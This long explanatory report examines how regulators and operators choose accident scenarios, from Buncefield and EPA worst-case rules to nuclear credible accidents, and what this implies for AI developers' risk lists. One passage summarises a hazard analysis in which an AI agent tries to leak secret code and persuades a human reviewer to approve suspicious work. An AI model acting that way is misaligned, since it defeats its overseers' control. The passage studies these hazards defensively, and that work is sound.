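In February 2006 the regulators sent a safety alert to about 1,100 operators of hazardous sites, then visited all 108 large fuel depots in Great Britain. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board said that depots should plan for a vapour cloud explosion as well as fires, and should check that local authorities had the information to do the same. The first recommendation in its later report on emergency planning was that operators and regulators ensure they had identified all foreseeable major incidents. Industry and regulators agreed on higher standards for every British site that stores large volumes of petrol. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

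The board also pressed HSE to review its planning advice and asked whether the advice should consider the likelihood of an accident more explicitly. But the board's first priority was to keep petrol inside the tanks. This was sensible while the explosion remained unexplained, because a switch that stops an overflow prevents every accident the overflow could cause, including those nobody has listed.

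### Unlisted or dismissed

*Prevention of atypical accident scenarios* (Paltrinieri, Cozzani and colleagues, 2012) calls accidents like Buncefield "atypical", meaning that they deviate from normal expectations, so common methods of risk assessment don't treat them as credible. Such a scenario may be missing because nobody thought of it, or because somebody considered it and set it aside. A better search can find the first kind, but somebody has to reopen an old judgement to recover the second.

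Both problems may have occurred at Buncefield. HSE and the operators had considered a vapour cloud explosion at the bay where road tankers loaded fuel, and had judged it less dangerous to the neighbours than a pool fire. The board's account doesn't make clear whether anyone had considered and rejected an explosion from a storage tank, or nobody had raised it. The operators had also failed to assess a fire in several tanks at once. The Competent Authority found that the site operator already knew about this scenario, so a better search for scenarios wouldn't have helped.

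Existing knowledge can also fail to reach the people who write the list. In 2001 an explosion at the AZF fertiliser factory in Toulouse killed 30 people and did about €1.5 billion of damage. It began in a warehouse of ammonium nitrate that had failed to meet specifications. The worst accident in the factory's safety reports was a fire in an ammonium nitrate store, although ammonium nitrate explosions had killed hundreds of people at Oppau in Germany in 1921 and at Texas City in 1947. Salzano (2010) cites both Toulouse and Buncefield as accidents missing from their sites' safety cases, but the omission at Toulouse is harder to excuse. Past accidents had already shown how destructive such an explosion could be, whereas the violence of the Buncefield explosion surprised specialists. Some knowledge may have been neglected at Buncefield too. In Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Buncefield* (2025), a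 twentieth-anniversary issue, Ivan Vince warns of a "corporate forgettory" and blames overlooked research.

### How AI developers build their lists

The safety policies of frontier AI developers mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting as ways to identify risks. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that none of the policies described a structured method in any detail. Experts may well be the best source of ideas about a harm that has never happened, but an outsider can't tell from a workshop's results which parts of the system the participants never discussed.

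HAZOP would be difficult to apply to the inside of an AI model because it needs a statement of what each part is meant to do, and developers don't have one. Analysts can instead apply Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the people, software and procedures around the model. They first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. Next they map which people and systems give commands to which others, and what information comes back. For each command, they ask whether it could be unsafe to omit it, give it when it shouldn't be given, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for the wrong length of time. Finally, they work out what might cause each unsafe case.

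At Buncefield, one such command was "close the inlet valve". An analyst who asked why that command might not be given would have had to look at the switch, the people who tested it and what they understood about the padlock. The questions serve the same purpose as HAZOP's guide words, but they apply as easily to a manager's order as to a valve.

Mylius tried the method on a published sketch of a safety case. In the sketch, an AI company uses an AI agent for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent, and wants to stop it from sending secret code outside the company. Mylius listed 18 hazards, chose one, and traced four unsafe commands to their possible causes. In one scenario, the security team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because the company is racing to finish a project and the team lacks the authority to insist. In others, the agent persuades a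 human reviewer to approve suspicious work, or a safeguard fails because of a software bug and nobody can check whether it worked.

Someone who thinks only about what the model can do could easily miss the first of these, since the delay is the company's own failure. The study is weaker evidence that STPA finds more than a workshop would, because Mylius didn't run a workshop on the same case for comparison and the original sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

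The test was also narrow, covering one threat model and an imagined company, and it produced no probabilities. More importantly, the 18 hazards came from earlier threat modelling. STPA can show many ways an agent might leak code, but an analyst who starts from leaked code won't discover a danger to public health. STPA is therefore more reliable for finding the causes of harms a developer has already chosen than for identifying new harms.

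STPA may take less work than developers fear. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied it to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects that would probably have led Google to prevent at least four major incidents if it had known about them earlier. Mylius recommends that AI companies begin with a similar trial on one threat model and compare the results with the risks they have already identified.

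### Signs that a list is incomplete

Reviewers can begin with the safeguards, because each one exists to prevent something. A high-level switch on a tank is there to prevent an overflow, so the list should include an overflow in which the switch fails. Similarly, if a developer filters dangerous biology questions, its list should include a user who gets past the filter.

The possible outcomes of a failure deserve as much attention as its causes. For the failure of a large tank of flammable liquid, HSE expects operators to consider several kinds of fire and possibly an explosion. Reviewers should be suspicious of a safety report in which every leak ends in a pool fire, or an AI safety case in which a thief uses stolen weights only for cyberattacks. They can also compare the list with accidents elsewhere, including in other countries, and ask why any similar accident is missing.

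Human error is another common gap. HSE warns inspectors about reports that cover an operator's failure to act but not a wrong action or a deliberate breach of the rules. Some reports cover only front-line operators and leave out maintenance staff and managers. Others omit cases where an equipment failure combines with a human mistake, as happened when Tank 912's gauge stuck and its switch had no padlock. A developer's list has the same gap if every safeguard in it depends on staff always following procedure, even when a launch date is close.

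Finally, reviewers should ask who wrote the list and what they left out. A contractor prepared the safety report for the company that operated Tank 912, and the company's board, which met twice a year, never scrutinised it. Anthropic has published a list of eight pathways by which its models might cause serious harm, so outsiders can at least check it for omissions. They could check more thoroughly if they also had a record of the scenarios that a developer considered and rejected, and why. If HSE had kept such a record for Buncefield, the explosions in Newark and Naples would have been grounds to reconsider the rejected scenarios.

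## Fixing the worst case by rule: US chemical plants

In Britain, a site's operator lists the possible accidents and inspectors then judge the list. In the United States, the EPA decides what the worst accident is, and the plant's owner only has to work out how far its effects would reach.

In 1990 Congress instructed EPA to write rules for preventing accidental chemical releases, and EPA issued the Risk Management Program rule in June 1996. It applies to any site that holds more than a set quantity of a listed toxic or flammable substance. The notice containing the rule, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996), put the number of sites at about 66,000. About 62,000 of them, including waterworks, cold stores and propane dealers, were outside the chemical and refining industries. Many small businesses have no technical staff, so a definition of the worst case that leaves them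 little to decide has practical advantages.

### The inputs to the worst case

The owner begins with the largest quantity in any single vessel or pipe. If a written procedure limits how full a vessel can be, the owner may use that limit instead of the vessel's capacity. EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity* gives two reasons for allowing this: such limits had a reliable record, and counting them would encourage more sites to adopt them. An owner who exceeds the limit without revising the analysis violates the rule. The owner must use a smaller vessel instead of the largest if its failure would affect people farther away, because it stands nearer the fence or holds its contents at a higher pressure.

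The rule also fixes how fast the substance escapes. It assumes that a toxic gas escapes over ten minutes, so a one-ton chlorine tank would release 200 pounds a minute. It assumes that a toxic liquid spills all at once, spreads into a pool one centimetre deep and evaporates from the surface. At that depth, 40 cubic metres of liquid would cover 4,000 square metres. For flammable substances, the original rule assumed that everything in the vessel turned to vapour and exploded.

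For toxic clouds, the owner must assume the light wind and very stable air of the chlorine example, unless local weather records show that conditions were never that bad in the previous three years.

An owner can count a safeguard only if it is passive, meaning it works without people, machinery or a supply of energy. Dikes, containment walls and buildings qualify if they would survive whatever broke the tank, such as an earthquake or an explosion. Automatic shut-off valves, water sprays and other active safeguards don't qualify, even if the site has a backup for each one. EPA excluded them because past accidents had disabled such equipment. For example, explosions had destroyed the pipes that supplied firefighting water. Under this rule, the owner of Buncefield could have counted the bund but not the switch that should have stopped the overflow. If a dike confines those 40 cubic metres of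 liquid to 400 square metres, the liquid evaporates about a tenth as fast. AI developers make a similar decision about safeguards when they choose whether to test a model with them removed.

Finally, the rule sets the level of harm at which the owner stops measuring distance. For a toxic gas, this is usually the concentration that nearly everyone could breathe for up to an hour without irreversible harm or symptoms that would stop them from protecting themselves. EPA rejected a higher, lethal concentration because it would have protected the public too little. The levels listed in EPA's *References for Consequence Analysis Methods* (1999) range from 200 parts per million for ammonia to 0.2 for phosgene. For an explosion, the limit is a pressure of 1 pound per square inch (psi), which was used to calculate both distances at the propane depot.

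### The alternative scenario

A site's owner must also analyse at least one milder accident, called an alternative release scenario, unless the site is exempt from most of the rule. This accident must be more likely than the worst case and should reach beyond the fence if any such accident could. Examples in the rule include torn hoses, leaking valves and joints, overfilled tanks and punctured containers. Owners must consider the site's accidents over the past five years and the failures they found in their hazard review. If no likely accident would reach the fence, EPA still expects the owner to report an alternative scenario.

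At more complex plants, the hazard review is a process hazard analysis, which the federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, has required since 1992. A team studies the plant with HAZOP or a similar method and must consider what would happen if its engineering controls or procedures failed. This includes severe accidents, but the team starts from specific causes, so it can recommend fixes such as a second valve or a better test. EPA accepts the analysis done for OSHA and requires a simpler review at less complex sites.

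| | Worst case | Alternative scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Largest amount in one vessel or pipe | Whatever the chosen accident would release |
| Weather | Light wind, very stable air | Typical for the site |
| Safeguards | Passive only | Passive and active |
| Harm level for flammables | Pressure of 1 psi | Pressure, heat, or the edge of the cloud that can burn |
| Number to report | One for all toxics, one for all flammables | One for each toxic, one for all flammables |

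A large site may have to report more worst cases if accidents in different places would affect different neighbours.

### The propane depot worked through

The distances for the propane depot come from a short formula. The version in EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1995), a supplement to the original proposal, can be written as

D = C × (n × m × h)^(1/3)

Here D is the distance in metres at which the pressure falls to 1 psi, m is the mass of fuel in kilograms, and h is the energy released by burning one kilogram, about 46.3 million joules for propane. The fraction of that energy that goes into the blast, n, varies a lot between explosions, and EPA chose 0.1 to be cautious. The constant C is about 0.102 in these units, based on an equivalent formula in EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009).

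The full tank holds 111,000 pounds, or 50,350 kilograms:

D = 0.102 × (0.1 × 50,350 × 46,300,000)^(1/3) ≈ 628 metres, or about 2,060 feet

With the shut-off valves working, the torn hose releases 69 pounds, or 31.3 kilograms:

D = 0.102 × (0.1 × 31.3 × 46,300,000)^(1/3) ≈ 54 metres, or about 175 feet

The tank holds about 1,600 times as much propane as the hose, but its explosion reaches only 12 times as far, because the distance grows with the cube root of the mass. The area inside the larger circle is nearly 140 times as great, and area matters more than distance when counting the people at risk.

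The gap between these accidents is wide. By the same formula, an explosion of about 12,700 pounds of propane, or 11% of the tank, would reach a house 1,000 feet away. That much could escape if the hose tore and the valves failed. An owner who reported only the two required scenarios would not have studied this accident or estimated how likely it was.

The size of the circle also depends on the constant C. The 1995 supplement set C at 0.15, which would have put the edge of the tank's circle at about 3,030 feet. Analysts who assume the same accident but use different values of C can therefore reach different conclusions about which houses are in danger.

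### The dispute over the definition

In its first proposal, in October 1993, EPA defined the worst case as the instantaneous loss of all the substance in a process. The owner had to assume that every safeguard failed. If a chemical ran through many connected vessels and pipes, the owner had to assume that all of them emptied at once.

Hundreds of commenters objected that the prescribed worst case could not happen in a complex system. They called it a "non-credible worst case" that would be of no use in informing the public and emergency planners. Some also argued that companies would be less willing to build dikes and other passive safeguards if they got no credit for them.

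Many commenters wanted a stricter rule, though EPA's account rarely names them. Some said owners should assume that all safeguards would fail, as had happened in past catastrophes. Others warned that staff might ignore written limits on how full a tank could be. Environmental groups wanted companies to assess harm to the natural environment as well as to people. Some commenters wanted mandatory modelling guidelines for every site so that the results would be comparable, and a number wanted companies to involve the public in preparing their plans.

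The 1995 supplement gave industry much of what it wanted. EPA based the worst case on the largest vessel or pipe instead of the whole process, allowed ten minutes for the release, and gave credit for passive safeguards and written limits. The argument continued, and *Defining Worst Case Releases for the EPA Risk Management Program* (Marx and Cornwell, 1996), a conference paper published a few months before the final rule, noted the criticism of EPA's definition.

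In the final rule, EPA refused two further requests to make the worst case milder. It kept calm weather as the default, although several commenters thought it too pessimistic, and it gave no credit for active safeguards. But it did not count material that might drain from equipment connected to the broken vessel, reasoning that the drainage would be hard to calculate and would probably make the release last longer without greatly increasing its rate.

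People who wanted a stricter rule got less of what they asked for. Owners have to list parks, wildlife refuges and similar places inside the circle, but they don't have to study the harm there, because EPA found little data on how the chemicals affect different species. EPA encouraged companies to involve the public but didn't require it. Emergency planners did get a separate alternative scenario for each toxic substance, since a plan for a chlorine leak may be little use for an ammonia leak.

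EPA initially proposed that owners assume active safeguards would fail even in these milder accidents. Commenters objected that this was unrealistic and gave companies no credit for installing safeguards, so EPA changed its position. It also dropped its original name for the accidents, "other more likely scenarios", because it thought the name suggested the accidents were certain to happen.

### The 1999 change for flammable liquids

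The American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, challenged the rule in court because it treated flammable liquids more harshly than toxic ones. Owners could assume that a spilled toxic liquid evaporated gradually from a pool, and that a dike reduced the pool's size, but they had to assume that a whole tank of flammable liquid turned to vapour and exploded. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1999) explains that EPA had thought fire safety concerns usually kept sites from putting dikes around flammable liquids. The institute replied that many sites did use dikes, in ways that kept a burning spill away from other tanks.

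EPA agreed to settle the case and amended the rule. For a flammable liquid, only the vapour that forms in the first ten minutes now counts towards the explosion. The same applies to a gas stored as a cold liquid if a dike would contain the spill at a depth of more than one centimetre. If 5% of the liquid evaporates in that time, the distance falls by 63%. The change does not affect the propane depot, because propane stored under pressure boils off almost immediately when its tank fails.

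The institute was right that the two treatments were inconsistent, and a pool of liquid does evaporate more slowly than the original rule assumed. But a pool can also be the wrong model, as the Buncefield spill showed six years later. Petrol there fell in droplets, and a calculation of only the vapour rising from a pool leaves out the vapour from falling droplets. A smaller spill could therefore produce a larger cloud than the official worst case.

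### Why EPA kept both scenarios

EPA required the worst case mainly to let people know that a plant might affect them, so that they could ask its owner and local officials about prevention. That purpose favoured choosing the accident that would reach farthest. EPA said in 1995 that neither emergency planning nor accident prevention should be based mainly on the worst case. Fire crews and planners needed scenarios they were more likely to face, and EPA let owners choose whichever of those would be most useful.

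The worst case, not the alternative scenario, also determines which sites are exempt from most of the rule's requirements. EPA explained that sorting sites by the alternative scenario would have required it to define that scenario more tightly as well. Owners would also have had a reason to choose a mild accident, which is harder to do when the scenario is based on the largest tank on the site.

Some commenters wanted EPA to sort sites by the likelihood of an accident. EPA answered that this depends on a site's equipment, maintenance, staff and safety systems, and that good data on these rarely exist. Using manufacturers' failure rates instead would add an error of unknown size. A defensible estimate could cost more than complying with the rule, and companies might challenge it in court. Delaware had tried a simple risk ranking of fewer than 100 sites, and its officials ended up doing much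 of the work for smaller businesses. The state advised EPA not to attempt a ranking nationally.

These are good reasons not to demand probabilities from 66,000 sites, most of them simple. They are weaker for a large refinery, whose engineers may already estimate how often its equipment fails. EPA did consider likelihood roughly when it placed nine industries, mostly with poor accident records, in the most demanding part of the programme. It judged a single site's record less informative than an industry's, since even ten years without a serious accident might not mean the site was safe.

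The White House council had dropped worst-case analysis from environmental reviews a decade earlier, partly because it invited endless speculation. EPA largely avoided that problem by defining in advance the accident to be analysed. An opponent of a propane depot can dispute the size of its largest tank, but can't make the owner analyse ever more elaborate disasters.

### How well the fixed definition works

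Two depots with the same tank and the same fuel should get the same circle if they use the same method, so a county can easily compare them and an inspector can easily check the result. Comparisons become less reliable when owners use different models, which the final rule allows. EPA had warned in 1995 that different models could give widely varying results and that none could reliably distinguish a four-mile danger zone from a five-mile one. EPA's own method is deliberately cautious, so a company that can afford a more detailed model may be able to report a smaller circle than a neighbour that uses EPA's tables.

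An owner can also shrink the circle by rearranging the site. Suppose the depot replaces its tank with ten separate tanks, each holding 11,100 pounds. The worst-case distance falls to about 960 feet, which puts the house at 1,000 feet outside the circle. With no other neighbours inside it and a clean recent record, the depot no longer needs a prevention programme. The depot may be safer, because no single failure can release as much. But it still holds the same amount of propane, with more valves and joints that could leak, and a fire could spread from tank to tank, as it did at Buncefield.

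The circle also looks the same whether the tank is new or badly corroded, so residents can't tell from it how likely an explosion is. The alternative scenario doesn't solve this, because the owner only has to choose a scenario more likely than the worst case and doesn't have to estimate how much more likely it is.

Some dangerous substances aren't on EPA's list. The 1995 supplement included a worst case for explosives, but EPA then proposed to remove explosives from the list and left them out of the final rule. Ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser ingredient that exploded at Toulouse, isn't listed either. In 2013 it exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. The depot had filed a plan under the rule for its ammonia tanks, but neighbours could not have learned about the explosion risk from even a perfect calculation for the ammonia.

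Security officials also feared that terrorists could use the worst-case results to choose targets, and Congress restricted public access in 1999. EPA and Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000) proposed terms for continued public access, and under the final version most people had to go to government reading rooms to see the results. This made the worst case much less useful for its main purpose, since few residents are likely to make a special trip to learn about a danger they haven't heard of.

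Amendments to the wider programme in 2017, 2019 and 2024 kept the two scenarios. In February 2026, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* proposed changes to several of the 2024 provisions, including those on outside audits, safer technology, natural hazards and public information. EPA took comments until 11 May, according to its *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule* page. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* states that several of the duties the proposal would change are due to begin in May 2027. EPA expects the changes to save companies at least $234 million a year, but its entry in the federal regulatory agenda, *View Rule*, states that they would not address accidents involving unlisted substances.

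## Judging which accidents are credible: nuclear reactors

EPA's worst case determines how much work a chemical plant's owner must do, but it doesn't stop anyone from building the plant. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, had to decide whether a reactor could be built on a particular site. It licensed reactors based on the worst accident its experts found believable. If it had used the worst accident anyone could imagine, it could have approved hardly any sites near the cities where people wanted the electricity.

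The danger in a power reactor comes from fission products, the radioactive material that builds up in the core as uranium atoms split. They keep producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so a core that loses its cooling water can melt and release them, though the reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb.

### From distance to containment

In 1947 the AEC formed a committee of scientists, chaired by the physicist Edward Teller, to review the safety of new reactors. Teller explained why they could not use ordinary trial and error: "The trials had to be on paper because the actual errors could be catastrophic." According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, the committee told designers to imagine the worst "plausible mishap" and show that the reactor could prevent it or limit the harm.

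The early government reactors had no containment building, the sealed steel or concrete shell that now surrounds most reactors. The committee therefore assumed that half the fission products would escape in a cloud. By 1948 it had a rule of thumb for the area that had to stay empty:

R = 0.01 × √P

Here R is the radius in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A reactor producing 10,000 kilowatts of heat needed a radius of one mile. A plant generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about three million kilowatts of heat, so it would have needed 17 miles. A person at the edge could still have received an extremely severe dose.

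Power companies wanted plants close to their customers, because long transmission lines are expensive. Containment was a way to do this. *Controlling the Atom* (1984), a history sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC's successor as regulator, describes how engineered safeguards gradually replaced distance in the 1950s. The Indian Point reactor got a double containment because it was 24 miles from New York City.

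### The Brookhaven report

In 1956 Congress was considering whether the government should insure the public against reactor accidents, and Senator Clinton Anderson asked the AEC how much damage one could do. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in March 1957 with a report usually known by its document number, WASH-740.

The study considered a hypothetical reactor that generated 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity about 30 miles from a major city. The reactor had run for 180 days and built up nearly its full stock of fission products. The study then calculated the harm to the public from three sizes of release, varying the weather and the size of the particles.

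| What escapes from the containment building | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None likely | None likely |
| All the noble gases and iodine, 1% of the strontium | 2 to 900 | 10 to 13,000 |
| Half of all fission products | 0 to 3,400 | 0 to 43,000 |

Estimated property damage from the largest release ranged from $500,000 to about $7 billion. The scientists chose pessimistic values where they were unsure, but they refused to call these figures an upper limit because rare weather combined with other bad luck could make the damage worse.

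They also asked experts how likely such a release was. Some declined to answer. Others guessed between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, numbers that the report admitted had "no demonstrable basis in fact". Using the most pessimistic guess, with 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident, the expected loss is

100 × 1/100,000 × 3,000 = 3 deaths a year

That gave the average person in the US about a one in 50 million chance of being killed in a given year. The scientists compared this with one in 5,000 for car accidents, though they called their own projection highly speculative.

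The worst-case figures were useful for writing an insurance law. In September 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which provided $500 million of government cover on top of what private insurers would sell. The same figures were a problem for licensing, because no reactor near a city could pass a test that assumed half its fission products would blow towards the city.

### The maximum credible accident

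The AEC's staff and advisers used the maximum credible accident as a middle ground between two approaches they considered mistaken. Planning for the worst conceivable accident would have limited reactors to sites hundreds of miles from any town, while crediting a reactor with enough safeguards and assuming that all of them worked would have made any site acceptable.

The "maximum credible accident" was, roughly, the most hazardous release that a single equipment failure or operating error could cause. For a water-cooled reactor, this was taken to be the complete break of a major pipe. In this scenario, the cooling water flashes into steam and escapes, the fuel melts, and some of the fission products reach the containment building, which stays intact.

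The Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962) legally required an applicant to assume an accident with "potential hazards not exceeded by those from any accident considered credible". The criteria didn't specify how likely an accident had to be to count as credible, or who should judge this. In practice, the commission's staff and its safety advisers decided.

The accident then fixed three distances:

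- Nobody could normally live in the exclusion area. A person at its edge for the first two hours had to receive no more than 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine.
- Around it lay a low population zone, with few enough residents to evacuate or shelter. A person at its outer edge had to stay within the same doses for as long as the radioactive cloud took to pass.
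- The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people had to be at least one and a third times as far away as the outer edge of that zone.

Before these criteria existed, the advisers judged each site separately. In 1958 a company applied to build a small reactor at Elk River, Minnesota. It calculated that a credible accident would give a thyroid dose of 4,800 rem at the boundary, sixteen times the later reference value. The advisers thought this much too high but recommended approval, on condition that the containment met its specified leak rate and the company acquired more land. When they reviewed their methods that autumn, one member pointed out that they had always assumed a maximum credible accident but never discussed how probable it was.

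The advisers resisted writing numbers into a regulation. Their outgoing chairman, Rogers McCullough, told Congress in 1960 that they feared the criteria would "acquire a sanctity beyond their value". Industry objected too, mainly because fixed distances would give too little credit for better engineering. The AEC compromised by issuing the criteria as a guide.

### How much depended on the containment

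A sample calculation published with the criteria makes it possible to see which assumption did most of the work. In it, DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues (1962), in *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites*, assumed that half the core's iodine reached the containment building and that half of this stuck to surfaces there. The rest leaked out at 0.1% a day. Ignoring the small loss from radioactive decay, the amount that escapes is

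Q = q × F × L × t

where q is the amount in the core, F the fraction airborne inside the building, L the leak rate and t the time. For each megawatt of heat, a core that has run for a long time holds about 25,100 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131. In the first two hours,

Q = 25,100 × 0.25 × 0.001 × 2/24 ≈ 0.52 curies

About one part in 48,000 of the iodine escapes. If the building were open from the start, all the airborne iodine, about 6,275 curies, could escape, 12,000 times as much. DiNunno and colleagues acknowledged that without the containment the consequences would rise by "many orders of magnitude".

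Critics could therefore object that the reasoning was circular. The regulators said a large release was not credible because the containment would stop it, and then tested whether the containment was adequate by analyzing an accident in which it worked. An AI developer reasons the same way if it says a biological attack is not credible because its filters would block an attacker's questions, and then tests the filters only on questions they were built to block.

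The defenders replied that they had assumed a pipe broke completely, which was very unlikely, and that emergency cooling then failed to save the fuel. They had also been pessimistic about almost everything that followed. DiNunno and colleagues estimated that assuming a constant leak made the doses 5 to 10 times too high. Shifts in the wind could cut the doses by a factor of 2 to 50, and about three-quarters of the time, better weather would cut them by a factor of 5 to 1,000. The calculation also left out any reduction from sprays and filters inside the building.

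They also argued that fission products had to get through three layers to escape: the metal cladding around the fuel, the cooling system's pipes and vessel, and the containment. The maximum credible accident already included the failure of two of these. The AEC said it had added a further precaution, distance from the nearest town, partly because worse accidents were conceivable.

The pessimistic assumptions protect against somewhat worse versions of the same accident, but they can't be relied on to make up for an open containment. The failure probabilities of safety layers can also be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. Three independent layers that each fail once in a hundred demands would all fail together once in a million, but if the third always fails when the first two do, the chance rises to one in 10,000.

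### The revision that the AEC withheld

In 1964 Congressman Chet Holifield casually asked the AEC to update the Brookhaven report before the insurance law came up for renewal. According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), some AEC officials expected better results because engineers had learned a lot in seven years. But reactors had grown, and the Brookhaven team now assumed an accident at one generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity, in which the core melted, every safeguard failed and a large hole opened in the containment.

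An early estimate was 45,000 deaths, compared with 3,400 in the 1957 estimate. Estimated damage was $17 billion, and contamination could cover an area the size of Pennsylvania. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* also gives an estimate of 100,000 injuries. The team soon decided to leave casualties out of its drafts because the numbers were so uncertain and alarming.

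Stanley Szawlewicz, an official in the division that promoted nuclear power, proposed instead studying "reasonable accidents that are still considered incredible by most standards". The scientists never seriously considered his proposal. It would also have undermined the AEC's case for the insurance law, because an accident in which the safeguards worked would do too little damage to need government cover. Commissioner John Palfrey pointed out to his colleagues that the AEC was in effect calling the risk "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the manufacturers to bear.

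Estimating probabilities didn't solve the AEC's problem either. A contractor examined about 1,500 reactor-years of operation and could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor per year. A record of that length can't support a much lower limit, even with no catastrophes in it. If p is the yearly chance per reactor, the probability of 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^1500, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.002. The far lower estimates in circulation, down to one in a billion, came from expert opinion.

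In June 1965 the AEC sent Congress a two-page letter saying that damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 report. The AEC published no figures, and when an activist asked for the new study, Palfrey said there wasn't one. Walker thinks the AEC had good reason to fear that opponents would exploit the numbers, but calls the decision to suppress them ill-advised. The AEC kept using a credible accident for licensing, and the public had no way to find out how much harm a more severe accident could cause.

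### From one accident to a design basis

As reactors grew, experts realised that a large melted core might break through the containment building. Regulators could no longer treat the building as an independent last layer of protection, so they put more weight on emergency cooling systems that would keep the core from melting.

The single maximum credible accident gave way to a set of design basis accidents, each of which the plant has to withstand. The complete pipe break stayed on the list, now mainly as the accident that the emergency cooling had to handle. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants* describes design basis accidents as "low-frequency, but credible". It distinguishes them from severe accidents, which involve several failures and are generally less likely but possibly worse.

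The British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer found this way of choosing accidents arbitrary. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that in 1967 Farmer proposed considering a whole range of accidents and setting a probability limit for each size of release. Frequency bands for new reactors came from the same idea.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) tried to estimate those probabilities. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent three years on it and published the final version in 1975. The team used event trees to trace how accidents could unfold at two American plants and fault trees to estimate how often each safeguard would fail.

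The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its more important finding for choosing scenarios was that small leaks, routine disturbances such as the loss of a pump, and human errors contributed more to this risk than a large pipe break, because they happen much more often. Suppose a large break occurs once in 10,000 years and a small leak once in 1,000, and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100 in either case. Small leaks would then melt the core ten times as often as large breaks.

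The estimates were less reliable. A review chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Later analyses had similar problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group critical of the industry, pointed to two plants in Kansas and Missouri built to the same design. Analysts at one plant had rated some events 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core than analysts at the other.

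Doubts this large make it risky to call a plant safe because its estimated total risk is low. They matter less for ranking accidents within one plant, at least where the same errors affect all the estimates. Regulators could therefore have acted on the warning about small leaks without trusting the estimate of one in 20,000.

### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, equipment failures at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania raised the pressure in the cooling system of its second reactor. A relief valve opened, as it should have, and then stuck open. The light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it had closed, and water escaped for more than two hours.

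The emergency cooling started automatically. A gauge misled the operators into fearing that the system was overfilling, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Water no longer covered much of the core, which was severely damaged. If they had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived the stuck valve.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, traced part of the blame to the choice of scenarios. Regulators and industry had studied what they considered the worst equipment failure, the break of a huge pipe, and assumed that a plant able to survive it could survive anything smaller. But a large break develops so fast that machines have to respond to it, while a small leak leaves time for people to intervene, and they could make it worse. Licensing rules also only required applicants to analyse single failures,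 so operators didn't train for two independent ones.

The small leak was a known danger. In September 1977 a valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also interfered with the cooling. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors urged it to issue clear instructions, but it still hadn't done so when the accident happened thirteen months later. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer and member of the commission, stressed in a separate statement, *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*, that others had analysed and predicted such an accident. Like the stuck gauge at Buncefield, the stuck valve was a familiar fault that nobody had followed through to its consequences.

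Part of the older approach worked. The strong containment building, designed for a large pipe break, also protected the public from a kind of accident its designers had neglected. It held most of the radioactive material, and the commission expected few or no additional cancer deaths; one projection averaged 0.7 among two million people. The siting distances were less adequate. The plant's low population zone extended only two miles, yet during the accident officials considered evacuating people up to 20 miles away. The commission recommended abandoning the zone and planning for a variety of accidents, especially smaller and more likely ones.

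### Fukushima

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011 began with a natural hazard larger than the plant's design allowed for. After an earthquake cut the outside power supply, the emergency generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of them, along with the electrical equipment that distributed their power. Three reactor cores melted, but one air-cooled generator in a separate building kept running and saved two other reactors on the site.

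Japan's official inquiries established what the owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known about the height of the water.

| | Height above sea level |
|---|---|
| Tsunami assumed in the 1966 licence | 3.1 metres |
| Estimate after a reassessment in 2002 | 5.7 metres |
| Ground beneath the four worst-hit reactors | 10 metres |
| TEPCO's calculation in 2008 | up to 15.7 metres |
| Flooding in 2011 | up to about 15.5 metres |

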